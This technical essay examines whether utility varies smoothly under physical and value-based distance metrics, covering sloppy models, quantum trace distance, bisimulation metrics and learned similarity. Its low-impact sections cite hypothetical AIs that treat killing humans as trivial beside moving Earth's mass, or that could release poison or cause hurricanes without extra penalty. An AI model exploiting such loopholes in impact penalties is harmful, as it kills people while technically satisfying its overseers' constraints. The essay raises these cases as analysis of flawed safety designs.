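Suppose that five of 1,000 directions have a curvature of 2 and the rest are flat. A move of length 0.1 in a random direction then lowers value by 0.00005 on average, while the same move in a steep direction lowers it by 0.01, 200 times as much. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which directions the world can move in. Wentworth argued that if constraints confine the world to flat directions, every reachable state near the optimum is nearly as good. If they allow movement in steep directions, pursuing a slightly wrong goal can move the world along one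 of them and lose a lot of value.

Wentworth acknowledged that the toy model has many problems. One is that a quadratic function has no jumps, so the model describes how utility might vary where it is already smooth but excludes cases like a reactor with a sharp melting point.

Scientific models often have uneven curvatures like these. Researchers call a model "sloppy" if its fit to data depends strongly on a few combinations of its parameters, called stiff directions, and hardly at all on many others. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* reports this pattern in every model examined. The stiff directions were usually mixtures of several parameters, so inspecting parameters one at a time wouldn't reveal them. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives examples whose curvatures differ by a factor of more than a million, which makes the models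 over a thousand times more sensitive in some directions than in others. But a plane fitted to data is not sloppy, because its fit depends about equally on every direction.

Sloppy models have no clear gap between steep and flat directions, unlike the simplest version of Wentworth's picture. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), their curvatures are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so any line between steep and flat is arbitrary. *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) connects this pattern to the robustness of living things, whose chemistry can vary widely in some directions without much changing how they behave.

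In all this work, curvature measures how much worse a model fits its data, so this work supports Wentworth's picture of utility only by analogy. The curvatures also depend on the units. Expressing a coordinate in millimetres instead of metres divides its curvature by a million, which can make a steep direction look flat. The 2007 paper uses logarithms of the biochemical parameters to compare relative changes. For states of the world, someone would have to decide how a millimetre of displacement compares with a degree of temperature before calling any direction steep.

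## Physical distance measures put to the test

The bound on lost value, 2Lε, depends on the distance metric through both L and ε. A metric can fail by putting states of very different value close together, which makes L large, or by putting states of equal value far apart, which makes the error ε large for any coarse model that ignores the difference between them.

Multiplying every distance by ten makes L ten times smaller and ε ten times larger, so only the product Lε matters. Suppose that two states at distance d differ in utility by J, so L is at least J/d. Suppose also that a coarse model makes the same prediction for two states at distance D, either of which might really occur. Whatever detailed state we take the prediction to stand for, it is at least D/2 away from one of them, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. So ε is at least D/2, and

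2Lε ≥ J · D/d.

If J is 0.5, guaranteeing a loss of less than 0.1 requires d to be more than five times D. The difference that matters has to be physically bigger than the differences the model leaves out.

We can test metrics on four pairs of states:

- **The letter:** a fertilised egg with and without the progeria mutation.
- **Death:** someone lying in bed alive, and the same person in the same position a minute after dying.
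- **The walk:** a 70-kilogram person before and after walking four metres across a room.
- **The air:** a room of 50 cubic metres before and after a shuffle of its air molecules that leaves temperature and pressure unchanged.

Suppose that the letter and death each lower utility by 0.5, counting the life that would have followed, and that the walk and the air don't change it. A useful metric must then assign large distances to the letter and death and small distances to the walk and the air.

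### Where the particles are

To compute the Hamming distance, we can list the position of every atom to the nearest nanometre and count the entries that differ. Changing the letter involves about 30 atoms, since it replaces one pair of DNA bases with another. Shuffling the air changes the entries of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ atoms, so for a model that ignores the arrangement of the air, 2Lε is at least 4 × 10²⁵. The measure works better for death, because water molecules drift much further than a nanometre in a minute and most atoms in the dead body are not where they would have been in the living one, but the walk changes just as many entries.

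Air molecules rearrange themselves without a deliberate shuffle. *Mean Free Path*, a page in the documentation for the software particula, gives the average distance an air molecule travels between collisions as about 66.5 nanometres. At a typical speed of 470 metres per second, a molecule collides about seven billion times a second. A small error in a model's prediction of one molecule's direction grows roughly a hundredfold from one collision to the next, because the molecule travels more than a hundred times its own width in between. The collisions also spread the error to other molecules, so the model soon has all of them in the wrong place.

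The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements. A million atoms that each move a millimetre count as much as one atom that moves a metre. If the letter moves 30 atoms by a nanometre each, its distance is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ metres, against 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for the air and 3 × 10¹⁴ for the walk. The distance for death is roughly 10¹³ metres, nearly all of it from blood that a beating heart would have moved elsewhere. By this measure, the walk is about 30 times as big a change as death. A sleeper also changes more in a minute than a corpse does, because the sleeper's blood keeps moving.

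Both of these metrics keep track of which atom is which. Transport distance instead treats atoms of the same element as interchangeable. It is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to turn one arrangement into the other. This solves the problem of the air, because every molecule has a similar one within a few nanometres that can take its place. The transport distance for shuffling 60 kilograms of air is therefore only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ kilogram-metres. For a death that leaves the body's matter an average of a tenth of a millimetre from where it would have been, it is 0.007 kilogram-metres.

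But the distance for the walk is 280 kilogram-metres, 40,000 times the distance for death, so a model that doesn't track where people stand has a bound of at least 20,000. The distance for the letter is about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which is tiny even compared with the distance for the air.

A measure that compares bodies only by their internal arrangement, ignoring where they are, would count a four-metre walk as no change. But the same walk could take a person from the pavement into the path of a lorry, so someone would have to decide when location matters.

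Predicting probabilities instead of a single outcome keeps some irrelevant detail from affecting the distance. If the predicted and true probability distributions over arrangements of the air are the same, the Wasserstein distance between them is zero, even though two individual arrangements may be far apart. But a wrong forecast of where people will stand still adds a lot to the distance.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that complete a task while changing the world as little as possible, describes a more extreme case. An AI notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human is a trivial change compared with displacing so much mass. The transport cost gives the same result, since it is higher for moving the Earth one nanometre than for carrying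 every human body ten kilometres.

### Temperature, density and other coarse quantities

Another option is to ignore individual particles and record only macroscopic quantities, such as the temperature and density of each cubic centimetre. The distance between two states could then be the average difference between corresponding cubes. Shuffling the air now produces a distance close to zero, because the density of a cubic centimetre of air normally fluctuates by only about two parts in ten billion.

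But the letter and death also change the recorded quantities very little. A minute after death, the body is still close to 37 °C and about as dense as before. The walk replaces air with flesh in about 70,000 cubes and flesh with air in as many others. If the letter changes none of the recorded quantities, no L exists, and the letter's effect on utility becomes part of r, the variation in value among states with the same summary.

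Recording more quantities helps, but someone has to choose them. Carbon monoxide has almost the same molecular mass as nitrogen, so a room where it makes up 0.4 percent of the air has almost the same temperature and density as a safe one, yet the gas can kill within an hour. Recording the air's chemical composition would reveal the carbon monoxide, but replacing 0.4 percent of the air with argon would change the composition just as much and harm nobody. The metric needs information about what is poisonous to people to make the carbon monoxide change large and the argon change small.

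Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to record billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the distance is the expected size of the largest difference in any feature. The features must be coarse enough to ignore the positions of atoms but detailed enough to reveal any significant change. They conclude from the orbit example that nobody can choose such features without specifying what matters to humans. The example of carbon monoxide and argon supports this, since the two changes are about equally large physically.

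### Total variation, and the results so far

Under total variation, any two different states are at distance 1, so L is at most 1, but all four pairs are equally far apart. If a model predicts a single detailed state, the bound is therefore 2 unless the model gets every atom right.

Predicting probabilities helps much less with total variation distance than with transport cost. Suppose the model assigns the right probabilities to arrangements of the air for the temperature it predicts, but that temperature is wrong by a ten-billionth of a degree. With 10²⁷ molecules, the total energy at a given temperature varies by such a small fraction that the predicted and true distributions hardly overlap, so their total variation distance is practically 1.

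| Distance measure | Letter | Death | Walk | Air | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a useful metric needs | large | large | small | small | |
| Hamming (atoms with a new position) | 30 | about 7 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | Letter too small; walk and air too large |
| Euclidean (metres) | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Letter too small; walk and air larger than death |
| Transport cost (kilogram-metres) | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.007 | 280 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Letter too small; walk too large |
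| Temperature and density | almost 0 | almost 0 | large | almost 0 | Letter and death too small; walk too large |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Walk and air as large as death |

The figures for death are rough and depend on how someone dies. They would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion about transport cost, and the margin is much wider for the letter.

### The quantum trace distance

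Utility is always Lipschitz under the trace distance, a metric from quantum mechanics, and chaos can't make trace distances grow. Both properties seem ideal. A quantum state determines the probability of every result of every possible measurement, and the trace distance T between two states is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one result. *Limitations of variational quantum algorithms* (2022) describes it as a measure of how distinguishable two states are globally. If someone flips a fair coin to choose which of the two states to prepare, the best possible measurement correctly identifies the state with probability (1 + T)/2.

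Physicists represent a quantum state by a matrix with trace 1, called a density matrix. (The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.) For states ρ and σ,

T(ρ, σ) = ½‖ρ − σ‖₁,

which is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of ρ − σ. An observable is a quantity that one could in principle measure, and it also has a matrix. If utility is an observable U with values between 0 and 1, its expected value in state ρ is tr(ρU), the trace of the product of the two matrices.

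To see that U is Lipschitz, write ρ − σ as P − N, where P contains the positive eigenvalues and N the negative ones with their signs reversed. Since ρ and σ both have trace 1, P and N have equal traces, and each trace is T. The values of U lie between 0 and 1, so tr(PU) and tr(NU) both lie between 0 and T. They therefore differ by at most T:

|tr(ρU) − tr(σU)| ≤ T(ρ, σ).

L is therefore at most 1, however jagged the utility function is. The result requires expected utility to be a probability-weighted average, so it does not apply to people who refuse every gamble on extinction.

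Chaos doesn't affect this limit. A closed quantum system evolves by a unitary transformation V, which turns ρ into VρV†, where V† reverses V. This leaves the eigenvalues of ρ − σ unchanged, so T stays constant. We saw that a utility function for the weather in 30 days can be a billion times steeper when written as a function of today's weather. Under the trace distance, L is at most 1 in both cases. If the system interacts with its surroundings and we look only at the system, T can shrink but can't grow, because discarding information can't make two states easier to tell apart.

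The explanation is that states which look almost the same to us are usually almost as far apart as possible from the start. Suppose that the position of one molecule follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, in the simplest kind of quantum wave packet. Moving the molecule by a distance a gives

T = √(1 − e^(−a²/4s²)).

This is 0.47 if a equals s, and 0.999 if a is five times s. If everything else in the world is the same, T for the whole world is also 0.999. Small shifts of many molecules add up. If all 1.25 × 10²⁷ molecules in the room each move by a ten-trillionth of s, T is about 0.98.

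All four test pairs are therefore practically 1 apart, as they were under total variation. A coarse model that leaves out one distinguishable molecule can have an error of 1, which makes its bound 2. The trace distance is useful for a few well-isolated atoms in a laboratory, whose state physicists can predict almost completely, but not for a model of a city.

*Low impact*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, considers an AI that is penalized for changing the world. If the penalty uses a quantum measure of this kind, every action gets the maximum penalty, because every action leads to a clearly different quantum state. The penalty therefore doesn't affect which action the AI chooses.

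Physicists have also developed a less extreme metric. *The Quantum Wasserstein Distance of Order 1* (2020) proposes a distance for systems with many parts that equals the Hamming distance when each part has a definite value. *The Wasserstein distance of order 1 for quantum spin systems* (2022) explains that two states are neighbours if they become identical when a single part is ignored, and that neighbours are at most 1 apart. According to *Learning quantum many-body systems from a few copies* (2021), the Lipschitz constant of an observable under this distance is the most its expected value can change between states that differ in only one part.

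In a system of a million molecules, misplacing one is now a small error. But the advantages of the trace distance disappear. If utility depends on a single part, the utility function's L is again enormous compared with the smallest possible value, as it was for genomes.

Distances can also grow over time. If n quantum bits are all off in one state and only the first bit is on in another, the states are 1 apart. An operation that flips all the other bits when the first is on leaves the all-off state unchanged and turns every bit on in the other. The trace distance between them is still 1, but they are now n apart. *Quantum Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that applications require knowing how much a physical process can expand this distance. Cell division increases distance in a similar way when it copies the progeria letter into trillions of cells.

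### Wallace's continuity axioms

Some arguments about rational choice in quantum mechanics assume that preferences are continuous. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, starts from the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branches of the universe. The quantum state gives each branch a weight, and according to the Born rule these weights are probabilities. Wallace proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose as if the Born rule were true, maximising the branches' weighted average utility.

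Wallace represents actions as unitary transformations and measures the distance between two of them by the operator norm. This is the largest distance between their results for any starting state, with states represented as vectors of length 1. Two of the axioms concern continuity:

- **Problem continuity:** if an action is available, so is every action sufficiently close to it.
- **Solution continuity:** if someone prefers one action to another, sufficiently small changes to either don't alter the preference.

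The argument for both is that no physically possible agent can act with unlimited precision. Someone with discontinuous preferences would have to make arbitrarily fine distinctions between actions.

Wallace uses these axioms only to rule out infinitely large or infinitely small differences in value and to extend the proof to actions with infinitely many possible rewards. The philosopher Huw Price suggests a rule that violates them, which is never to accept terrible suffering in any branch, however low its weight. Someone who follows this rule prefers a large reward to a small one, but prefers the small one to the large one combined with any weight of torture. As that weight approaches zero, the action gets arbitrarily close to the large reward alone, yet the person still prefers the small reward. Someone who refuses every gamble on extinction shows the same pattern. Wallace thinks the case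 for continuity is strong, but says the proof could accommodate someone who follows Price's rule by allowing infinite utilities.

Wallace's continuity is mainly about the weights of outcomes, like the continuity axiom of ordinary expected utility theory. Both allow nearly identical outcomes to differ greatly in value. An action that leads to an egg with the progeria letter is far from one that leads to the same egg without it, because the resulting quantum states are perfectly distinguishable.

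The theorem does imply a Lipschitz condition, but an empty one, because it holds for any assignment of utilities between 0 and 1. Wallace's expected utility is the sum of each reward's weight times its utility, which is the expected value of an observable. Two actions at distance δ lead to states with a trace distance of at most δ, so their expected utilities differ by at most δ.

The argument from limited precision is about what people can aim for, which is different from what they value. In the noisy greenhouse, the expected value of a thermostat setting changes gradually even though the plants die at one exact temperature. People can also care about differences they can't detect or control. For example, parents had reason to hope for a child without progeria long before anyone could read a genome.

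*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) accepts that the proof is mostly correct but disputes the axioms. It argues that limited precision doesn't guarantee continuous preferences even about actions. Suppose someone can bet on the spin of an electron, winning $1,000 if it is up and paying $1,000,000 if it is down. If they prepare the electron perfectly, the result is up in every branch and the bet is attractive. But any imprecision creates some branches where they pay. Someone who doesn't yet accept the Born rule has no reason to ignore these branches just because their weight is low, and might refuse the bet.

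This is a serious problem for Wallace, who wants to derive the Born rule without assuming that low-weight branches matter little. It matters less to people who already treat the weights as probabilities. For them, if the bet loses in branches with a total weight of one in a billion, the expected winnings fall by about a tenth of a cent.

### Differences that nobody cares about

A purely physical metric would be convenient for AI safety. *The mathematics of reduced impact* describes an AI that maximises a utility function while minimising a penalty for how much its decisions affect the world. If physical distance were a good guide to importance, designers could write such a penalty without first specifying everything people value.

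Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that the size of a physical change doesn't determine how much it matters to people. Turner, who also discussed steep and flat directions with Wentworth, thinks people judge how big a deal an event is by how it affects their ability to get what they want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be a huge physical change, but it wouldn't matter to us. Losing one's keys or failing an important exam can matter a lot, even though it changes very little physically.

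Turner also asks readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus without knowing what anything is made of. The bonus would presumably feel just as important as it does to someone who knows about atoms. This suggests that people don't judge importance by measuring changes in a detailed physical description, but some physical metric could still happen to agree with their judgements. The test pairs are stronger evidence against the particular metrics considered here.

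TurnTrout accepts that something must be physically different for an event to matter, so utility depends on the physical state, but this doesn't limit how steeply utility can change as the state changes. In a comment on the post, Wentworth questions even whether utility depends on the physical state. He points out that people's utility functions take variables in their own models of the world as inputs, and these need not correspond to anything real. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, it isn't clear which physical states they should prefer.

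The most common objection to physical measures of impact is that irrelevant details dominate them. Naiff and Goel note that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and that most of these changes are insignificant. The effects also spread, so lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and lead to the birth of a different person. According to Arbital, this could make a penalty dangerously permissive. If every action eventually moves all the air in the atmosphere, an AI incurs no extra penalty for moving it in a way that causes a hurricane.

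Naiff and Goel suggest counting only effects that one can predict to some extent. One objection, raised on Arbital, is that an AI could then release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. This is a good objection to a measure that checks each person's fate separately, because each person's risk might change very little. A measure that compares probability distributions over whole outcomes would still register the extra deaths. But it would need a ground metric that counts a death as a large change, and none of the physical metrics above does this without also counting some harmless change as just as large.

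In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Ricardo Meneghin doubts that air molecules are a real problem. He argues that a useful agent would represent the things that affect its goals, not every atom it displaces. Humans would feature prominently because they can help or obstruct it. Distances within the agent's model would then be a reasonable measure of impact.

This could well remove the air molecules from the metric. But an agent's model distinguishes the states that matter for its own goals, which may not be the ones that matter to us. An AI that manages a warehouse might track exactly where each worker stands and have no variable for carbon monoxide in the air. If its designers add that variable because the gas kills people, they are using information about human values to build the metric.

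## Distance measures built from consequences or from values

Physical metrics fail because they contain no information about what matters to people, so one could simply add it. The most direct way is to use the difference in utility as the distance:

d_U(x, y) = |U(x) − U(y)|.

The Lipschitz constant of U is then 1 by definition, however jagged U is in physical space. By construction, the distance also gives the right answer for all four test pairs. (Different states that are equally good are at distance 0, so d_U isn't strictly a metric. Adding it to a physical metric fixes this and keeps L at or below 1.)

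But the abstraction error ε also changes, becoming the largest difference in utility between a predicted and a true outcome. The bound 2Lε then only means that a planner loses at most twice the model's worst error about value. This is circular, because the bound was supposed to derive an error about value from an error about the world. For the reactor with a meltdown threshold, the bound is again about 1.4, too large to rule anything out. Adding a physical metric can only make ε larger.

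Writing down d_U is also almost as hard as writing down U, because anyone who has d_U can work out U with the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two states at distance 1 must be a best and a worst state, and the question is whether the first of them is the worst. The utility of any other state is then its distance from the worst one.

### Bisimulation metrics

A less circular approach is to call two states close if they have similar consequences. The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent chooses an action, which together with the current state determines the agent's reward, between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the possible next states. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards if the agent starts in s and acts as well as possible, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it between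 0 and 1. In the case of the two fertilised eggs, the reward corresponds to the present value u and V to the value of the history that follows.

Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, object that this is too strict. Probabilities usually come from estimates, and two states that are practically the same stop being bisimilar if one estimate changes slightly. They replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance, which in its most natural weighting is

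d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ)·|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ·W_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the ground metric. Two states are therefore close if, for every action, they give similar rewards and lead with similar probabilities to states that are themselves close.

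Since d appears on both sides, one finds it by setting every distance to 0, calculating the right-hand side, using the results as the new distances, and repeating. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) proves that such a process converges to a unique answer, because each round shrinks the gap between any two candidate distances by at least a fixed factor.

Suppose a reactor core can be safe, hot or melted, and the operator has no choice of action. A safe core stays safe and a melted core stays melted. A hot core has just passed 601 °C, and emergency cooling has an even chance of making it safe within the hour. Otherwise it melts. Safe and hot cores give a reward of 1 per hour, a melted core gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

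| Round | Safe–hot | Safe–melted | Hot–melted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.19 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.0855 | 0.271 | 0.1855 |
| Limit | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

Round 1 compares only the current rewards, so the distance between the safe and hot cores is still 0. Round 2 also compares their next states. The safe core will stay safe, while the hot core is equally likely to be safe or melted. Turning one distribution into the other means moving half the probability from "safe" to "melted", which round 1 put 0.1 apart, so the new distance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. After 44 rounds, every distance is within 0.01 of its limit. For the safe and hot cores, which differ by a hundredth of a degree, that limit is 0.45.

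### Why optimal value is Lipschitz

In this example the distances exactly match the differences in optimal value, since V is 1 for the safe core, 0.55 for the hot one and 0 for the melted one. In general, a difference in optimal value is never larger than the distance. Ferns and colleagues prove this by calculating values and distances in parallel. Let V₀ be 0 everywhere, and let

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ)·r(s, a) + γ·E(Vₙ) ],

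where E(Vₙ) is the expected value of Vₙ in the next state. These functions converge to V.

Suppose that after n rounds, Vₙ never differs between two states by more than their distance dₙ. Then Vₙ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under dₙ, so its expected values under two distributions differ by at most their Wasserstein distance. For any one action, the next round's values for s and s′ therefore differ by at most (1 − γ) times the difference in reward plus γ times that Wasserstein distance. The best actions in the two states may not be the same, but two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference for a single action. So Vₙ₊₁ never differs by more than dₙ₊₁. The claim holds in round 0, when everything is 0, and hence in every round and in the limit:

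|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

Nixon's distance between histories compared only future observations, which is why L could be as high as 110 in the Tiger problem. Bisimulation metrics include the rewards in the distance, so L is at most 1.

They can also separate states that are equally good. For example, one safe core might have a working override switch that would melt it, while another has a broken switch. A sensible operator never presses the switch, so both cores have an optimal value of 1. But the formula takes the maximum over all actions, including pressing the switch, so the distance between the cores is at least 0.9. A model that got the switch wrong would have a large ε even though the mistake would never lead to a worse outcome.

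Calculating the metric can be harder than calculating the values it is supposed to bound. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that each Wasserstein distance takes up to about |S|³·log|S| steps for |S| states, and each round of the calculation needs one such distance for every action and pair of states. A single linear program with one variable per state gives the optimal values. Someone with a complete model of a small world therefore gains little by using the metric as a shortcut to those values.

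The metric is more useful for simplifying a model. Ferns and colleagues merge states that lie within some tolerance of a chosen central state. The resulting error in V is at most twice the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires a tolerance below 0.005. In their test on a five-by-five grid, the errors were smaller than this simple bound.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) applies the same recursion to states in two different models, which is closer to what measuring abstraction error requires. The distance between a state in one model and a state in the other bounds the difference between their optimal values. Suppose a model has the right rewards and each of its one-step predictions is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the truth. With γ at 0.9, the result implies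 that V is wrong by at most 0.09. This guarantee converts a bound on prediction error into a bound on value error, but it requires the right rewards, and total variation treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong.

### Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers want metrics because an agent can't visit every state, so it has to guess the value of a new state from similar ones. In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) compared how well different metrics support such guesses in 100 randomly generated environments, each with 200 states and five actions. They revealed the optimal values of some states and gave every other state the value of its nearest revealed neighbour.

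The original bisimulation metric did poorly, and Le Lan and colleagues conclude that it is too conservative. A "lax" version, which can match an action in one state with a different action in the other, did best. If two rooms are mirror images, for example, going left in one can count as going right in the other. A distance built directly from the values of particular actions was best at predicting those values, as one would expect. The lax version couldn't generalise on that task.

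Discounting is also a problem for anyone who thinks later outcomes matter as much as earlier ones, but without it the repeated calculation may never converge to a finite distance. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) instead defines the distance by a game between a challenger and a matcher. The challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, and the matcher answers with an action in the other state. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards. The matcher also decides how to pair the random moves to the next two states, and the game continues from there. The distance is the highest expected total the challenger can force.

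Zurek and colleagues prove that this distance still bounds differences in optimal total reward when those totals are finite. When rewards continue forever, it bounds the lasting advantage of starting in one state rather than another, as long as the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. But the bound can be infinite even when this advantage is small. In one example, the states form a circle, and the only actions are to stay put or try to move one step anticlockwise. The challenger can stop the two positions from ever meeting by switching which one it controls, so any two different states are infinitely far apart. If the challenger must always control the same position, the matcher can chase it until they meet. Under some further conditions, this gives a finite distance, but it bounds how much better the first state is than the second, not the reverse.

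In principle, bisimulation metrics solve the problem of irrelevant detail. Two camera images that differ only in a video playing in the background are at distance 0 if the video affects neither the rewards nor anything that leads to them. The same is true of two states that differ only in how the air molecules are arranged. In practice, researchers train neural networks to approximate these distances, and the benefits are less clear. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five such methods and some simpler baselines on 370 combinations of tasks and distractions. When they isolated the part of training that teaches the metric, it barely improved the networks' ability to filter out distractions. One method's success on tasks without images came largely from training the network to predict its own future internal states and from rescaling those states.

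### Distances from a family of utility functions

All the value-based distances so far assume a single reward or utility function. Someone who is unsure which one is right can instead list a family F of candidates and use their largest disagreement about two distributions over outcomes:

D_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[U] − E_Q[U]| for any U in F.

For two definite states, this distance is the largest difference in utility that any member of the family assigns to them, so every member has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to it. If the model's predictions are always within ε of the truth by this distance, a planner who maximises any member of the family loses at most 2ε in that member's utility.

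Suppose people agree that the value of a life is a weighted average of its scores for health, income and friendship, each from 0 to 1, but disagree about the weights. Each member of F then uses a different set of weights. A weighted average of the three differences in expected score is never larger than the largest difference, and equals it when that score gets all the weight, so the largest difference is the distance. If a model's predictions are off by at most 0.02 for health, 0.05 for income and 0.01 for friendship, ε is 0.05 and the planner loses at most 0.1, whatever the right weights are.

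But the family has to include everything that matters. If privacy also deserves some weight, two lives with the same health, income and friendship are at distance 0 even if one is under constant surveillance. No L can then make the true utility function Lipschitz. A less serious omission only adds slack. If the true U is never more than η away from some member of the family, then

|U(x) − U(y)| ≤ D_F(x, y) + 2η,

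because the member's difference is at most D_F and U may depart from it by η at each end.

Enlarging the family guards against omissions but increases the distances and therefore ε. If F contains every function between 0 and 1, D_F is the total variation distance. If F contains every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under some ground metric, D_F is the Wasserstein distance, by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Ferns and colleagues calculate the Wasserstein distance this way, searching for the scoring of states whose expected value differs most between two distributions. Choosing between total variation and Wasserstein distance is therefore partly a choice, even if unstated, about which utility functions to allow for.

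Le Lan and colleagues propose a related distance between two states, the largest difference in the value of any action under any policy (a rule for choosing actions). This makes the value function of every policy Lipschitz with a constant of 1. However, all the functions use the same rewards, so the distance allows for uncertainty about how the agent will behave but not about what is good.

### Whether the right distance is value-laden

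An AI alignment researcher who had abandoned a project of this kind warns that reducing a problem to finding the right distance function probably makes it harder. The right distance function is probably value-laden, meaning that one can't define it without information about what people value. Finding it would then be as difficult as getting an AI system to have the right values.

Part of the evidence is a small group's failed attempt to define when two algorithms are similar. They translated the problem into one about mathematical proofs and tried counting two proofs as similar if small edits could turn one into the other while keeping every intermediate version valid. But if a long proof has a completely different one-line alternative, one can add that line as a small edit and then delete the original proof bit by bit. The definition therefore counts the two proofs as similar although they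 share no ideas. The researcher also looked through a reference work on distances, more than 700 pages long, and found almost none that made a vague concept clearer.

One reply is that distances that are hard to write down may not be hard to learn. Face recognition systems, for example, learn a distance under which photographs of the same person are close. The researcher accepted that learned distances can be a practical solution and narrowed the claim to distances that someone has to specify in full, as in a formal proof that a system is safe.

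I think both sides are partly right, but the face example needs labels identifying which photographs show the same person. A distance that reflects human values would need something similar, such as people's judgements about which differences matter. Learning the distance would still require those judgements, though nobody would have to write them as a formula.

### Shah and Wentworth on learned similarity

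The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and John Wentworth, who proposed the picture of steep and flat directions, disagreed about how well machine learning can find suitable distances. Wentworth argued that two outcomes may be close in terms of human concepts but far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the reverse. Shah replied that machine learning seems good at finding suitable distances, since learned systems recognise images and speech well even though simple handwritten rules for those tasks also break easily.

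Wentworth answered that a system can predict well without seeing things the way people do. For safety, a system should treat two things as similar exactly when people do. Adversarial examples suggest that image classifiers don't do this. Shah attributed this to the training data, and predicted that a system that could also touch, hear and interact with things would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth largely agreed about trees but not about values, because nobody knows what the right distance between values is or how to tell whether a system has learned it.

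Shah and Wentworth turned out to disagree mainly about verification. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth considered such a prediction nearly useless for safety unless someone could check it. Wentworth compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, where an engineer still wants a simulation even if the records of existing bridges suggest that a scaled-up standard design will probably stand. Another commenter objected that the goal is for things to go well, and that verification is only one way to achieve that.

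Wentworth is right about guarantees like 2Lε, which are only as good as the evidence for L. Random tests provide poor evidence. If 3,000 random pairs of states contain no violation of a Lipschitz condition, one can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one pair in 1,000 violates it, but such a test would almost certainly miss the progeria letter. Shah's prediction could still be correct, and a system could behave well even if no one could prove a bound for it.

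### Evidence from human and machine similarity judgements

More recent evidence supports part of Shah's view. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked people to rate the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions and to judge how similar the actions were. They also collected similarity judgements from a range of language models. A simple learning agent then used one model's similarity judgements to generalise from actions it had tried to other actions. They trained the agent with feedback on 25 of the actions and tested it on the other 25.

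Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's chose better actions and made fewer immoral choices, both while learning and on the new actions. The pattern was broadly the same for ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, but human-like similarity didn't significantly help with new actions when the rating was how difficult an action is. When the reward was the number of characters in the description, a distance based on length worked better than human-like similarity.

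Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted the similarity judgements by varying amounts. Performance fell as the corruption increased, and past a certain point the agent did worse than one that ignored similarity. These simulations are weaker evidence about human concepts than the experiment with human similarity judgements, because the uncorrupted similarities came from the morality scores themselves. That is close to using d_U, so the agent started with much of what it was supposed to learn.

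Still, it compares language models that differ in many other ways, and all the human ratings came from English speakers in the United States. It also measures agreement by a rank correlation over all 1,225 pairs of 50 actions. If a model matched people perfectly except that it ranked the least similar pair as the most similar, the correlation would fall by only about 0.005. So a high correlation, though good evidence that an agent will learn efficiently, doesn't rule out a disastrous mistake about one pair.

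### How much a metric must contain about values

A useful metric doesn't require the exact utility function. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of features such as health and friendship, and the distance is the sum of the differences in those features, each multiplied by a guessed weight. If every guess is within a factor c of the true weight, L is at most c, and ε is at most c times what it would be with the true weights. The bound on lost value is then at most c² times what the true weights would give. If the true weights give a bound of 0.02, guesses that are off by up to a factor of two give a bound of at most 0.08. The metric also doesn't need to encode which direction is better, since the distance between health and illness is the same both ways.

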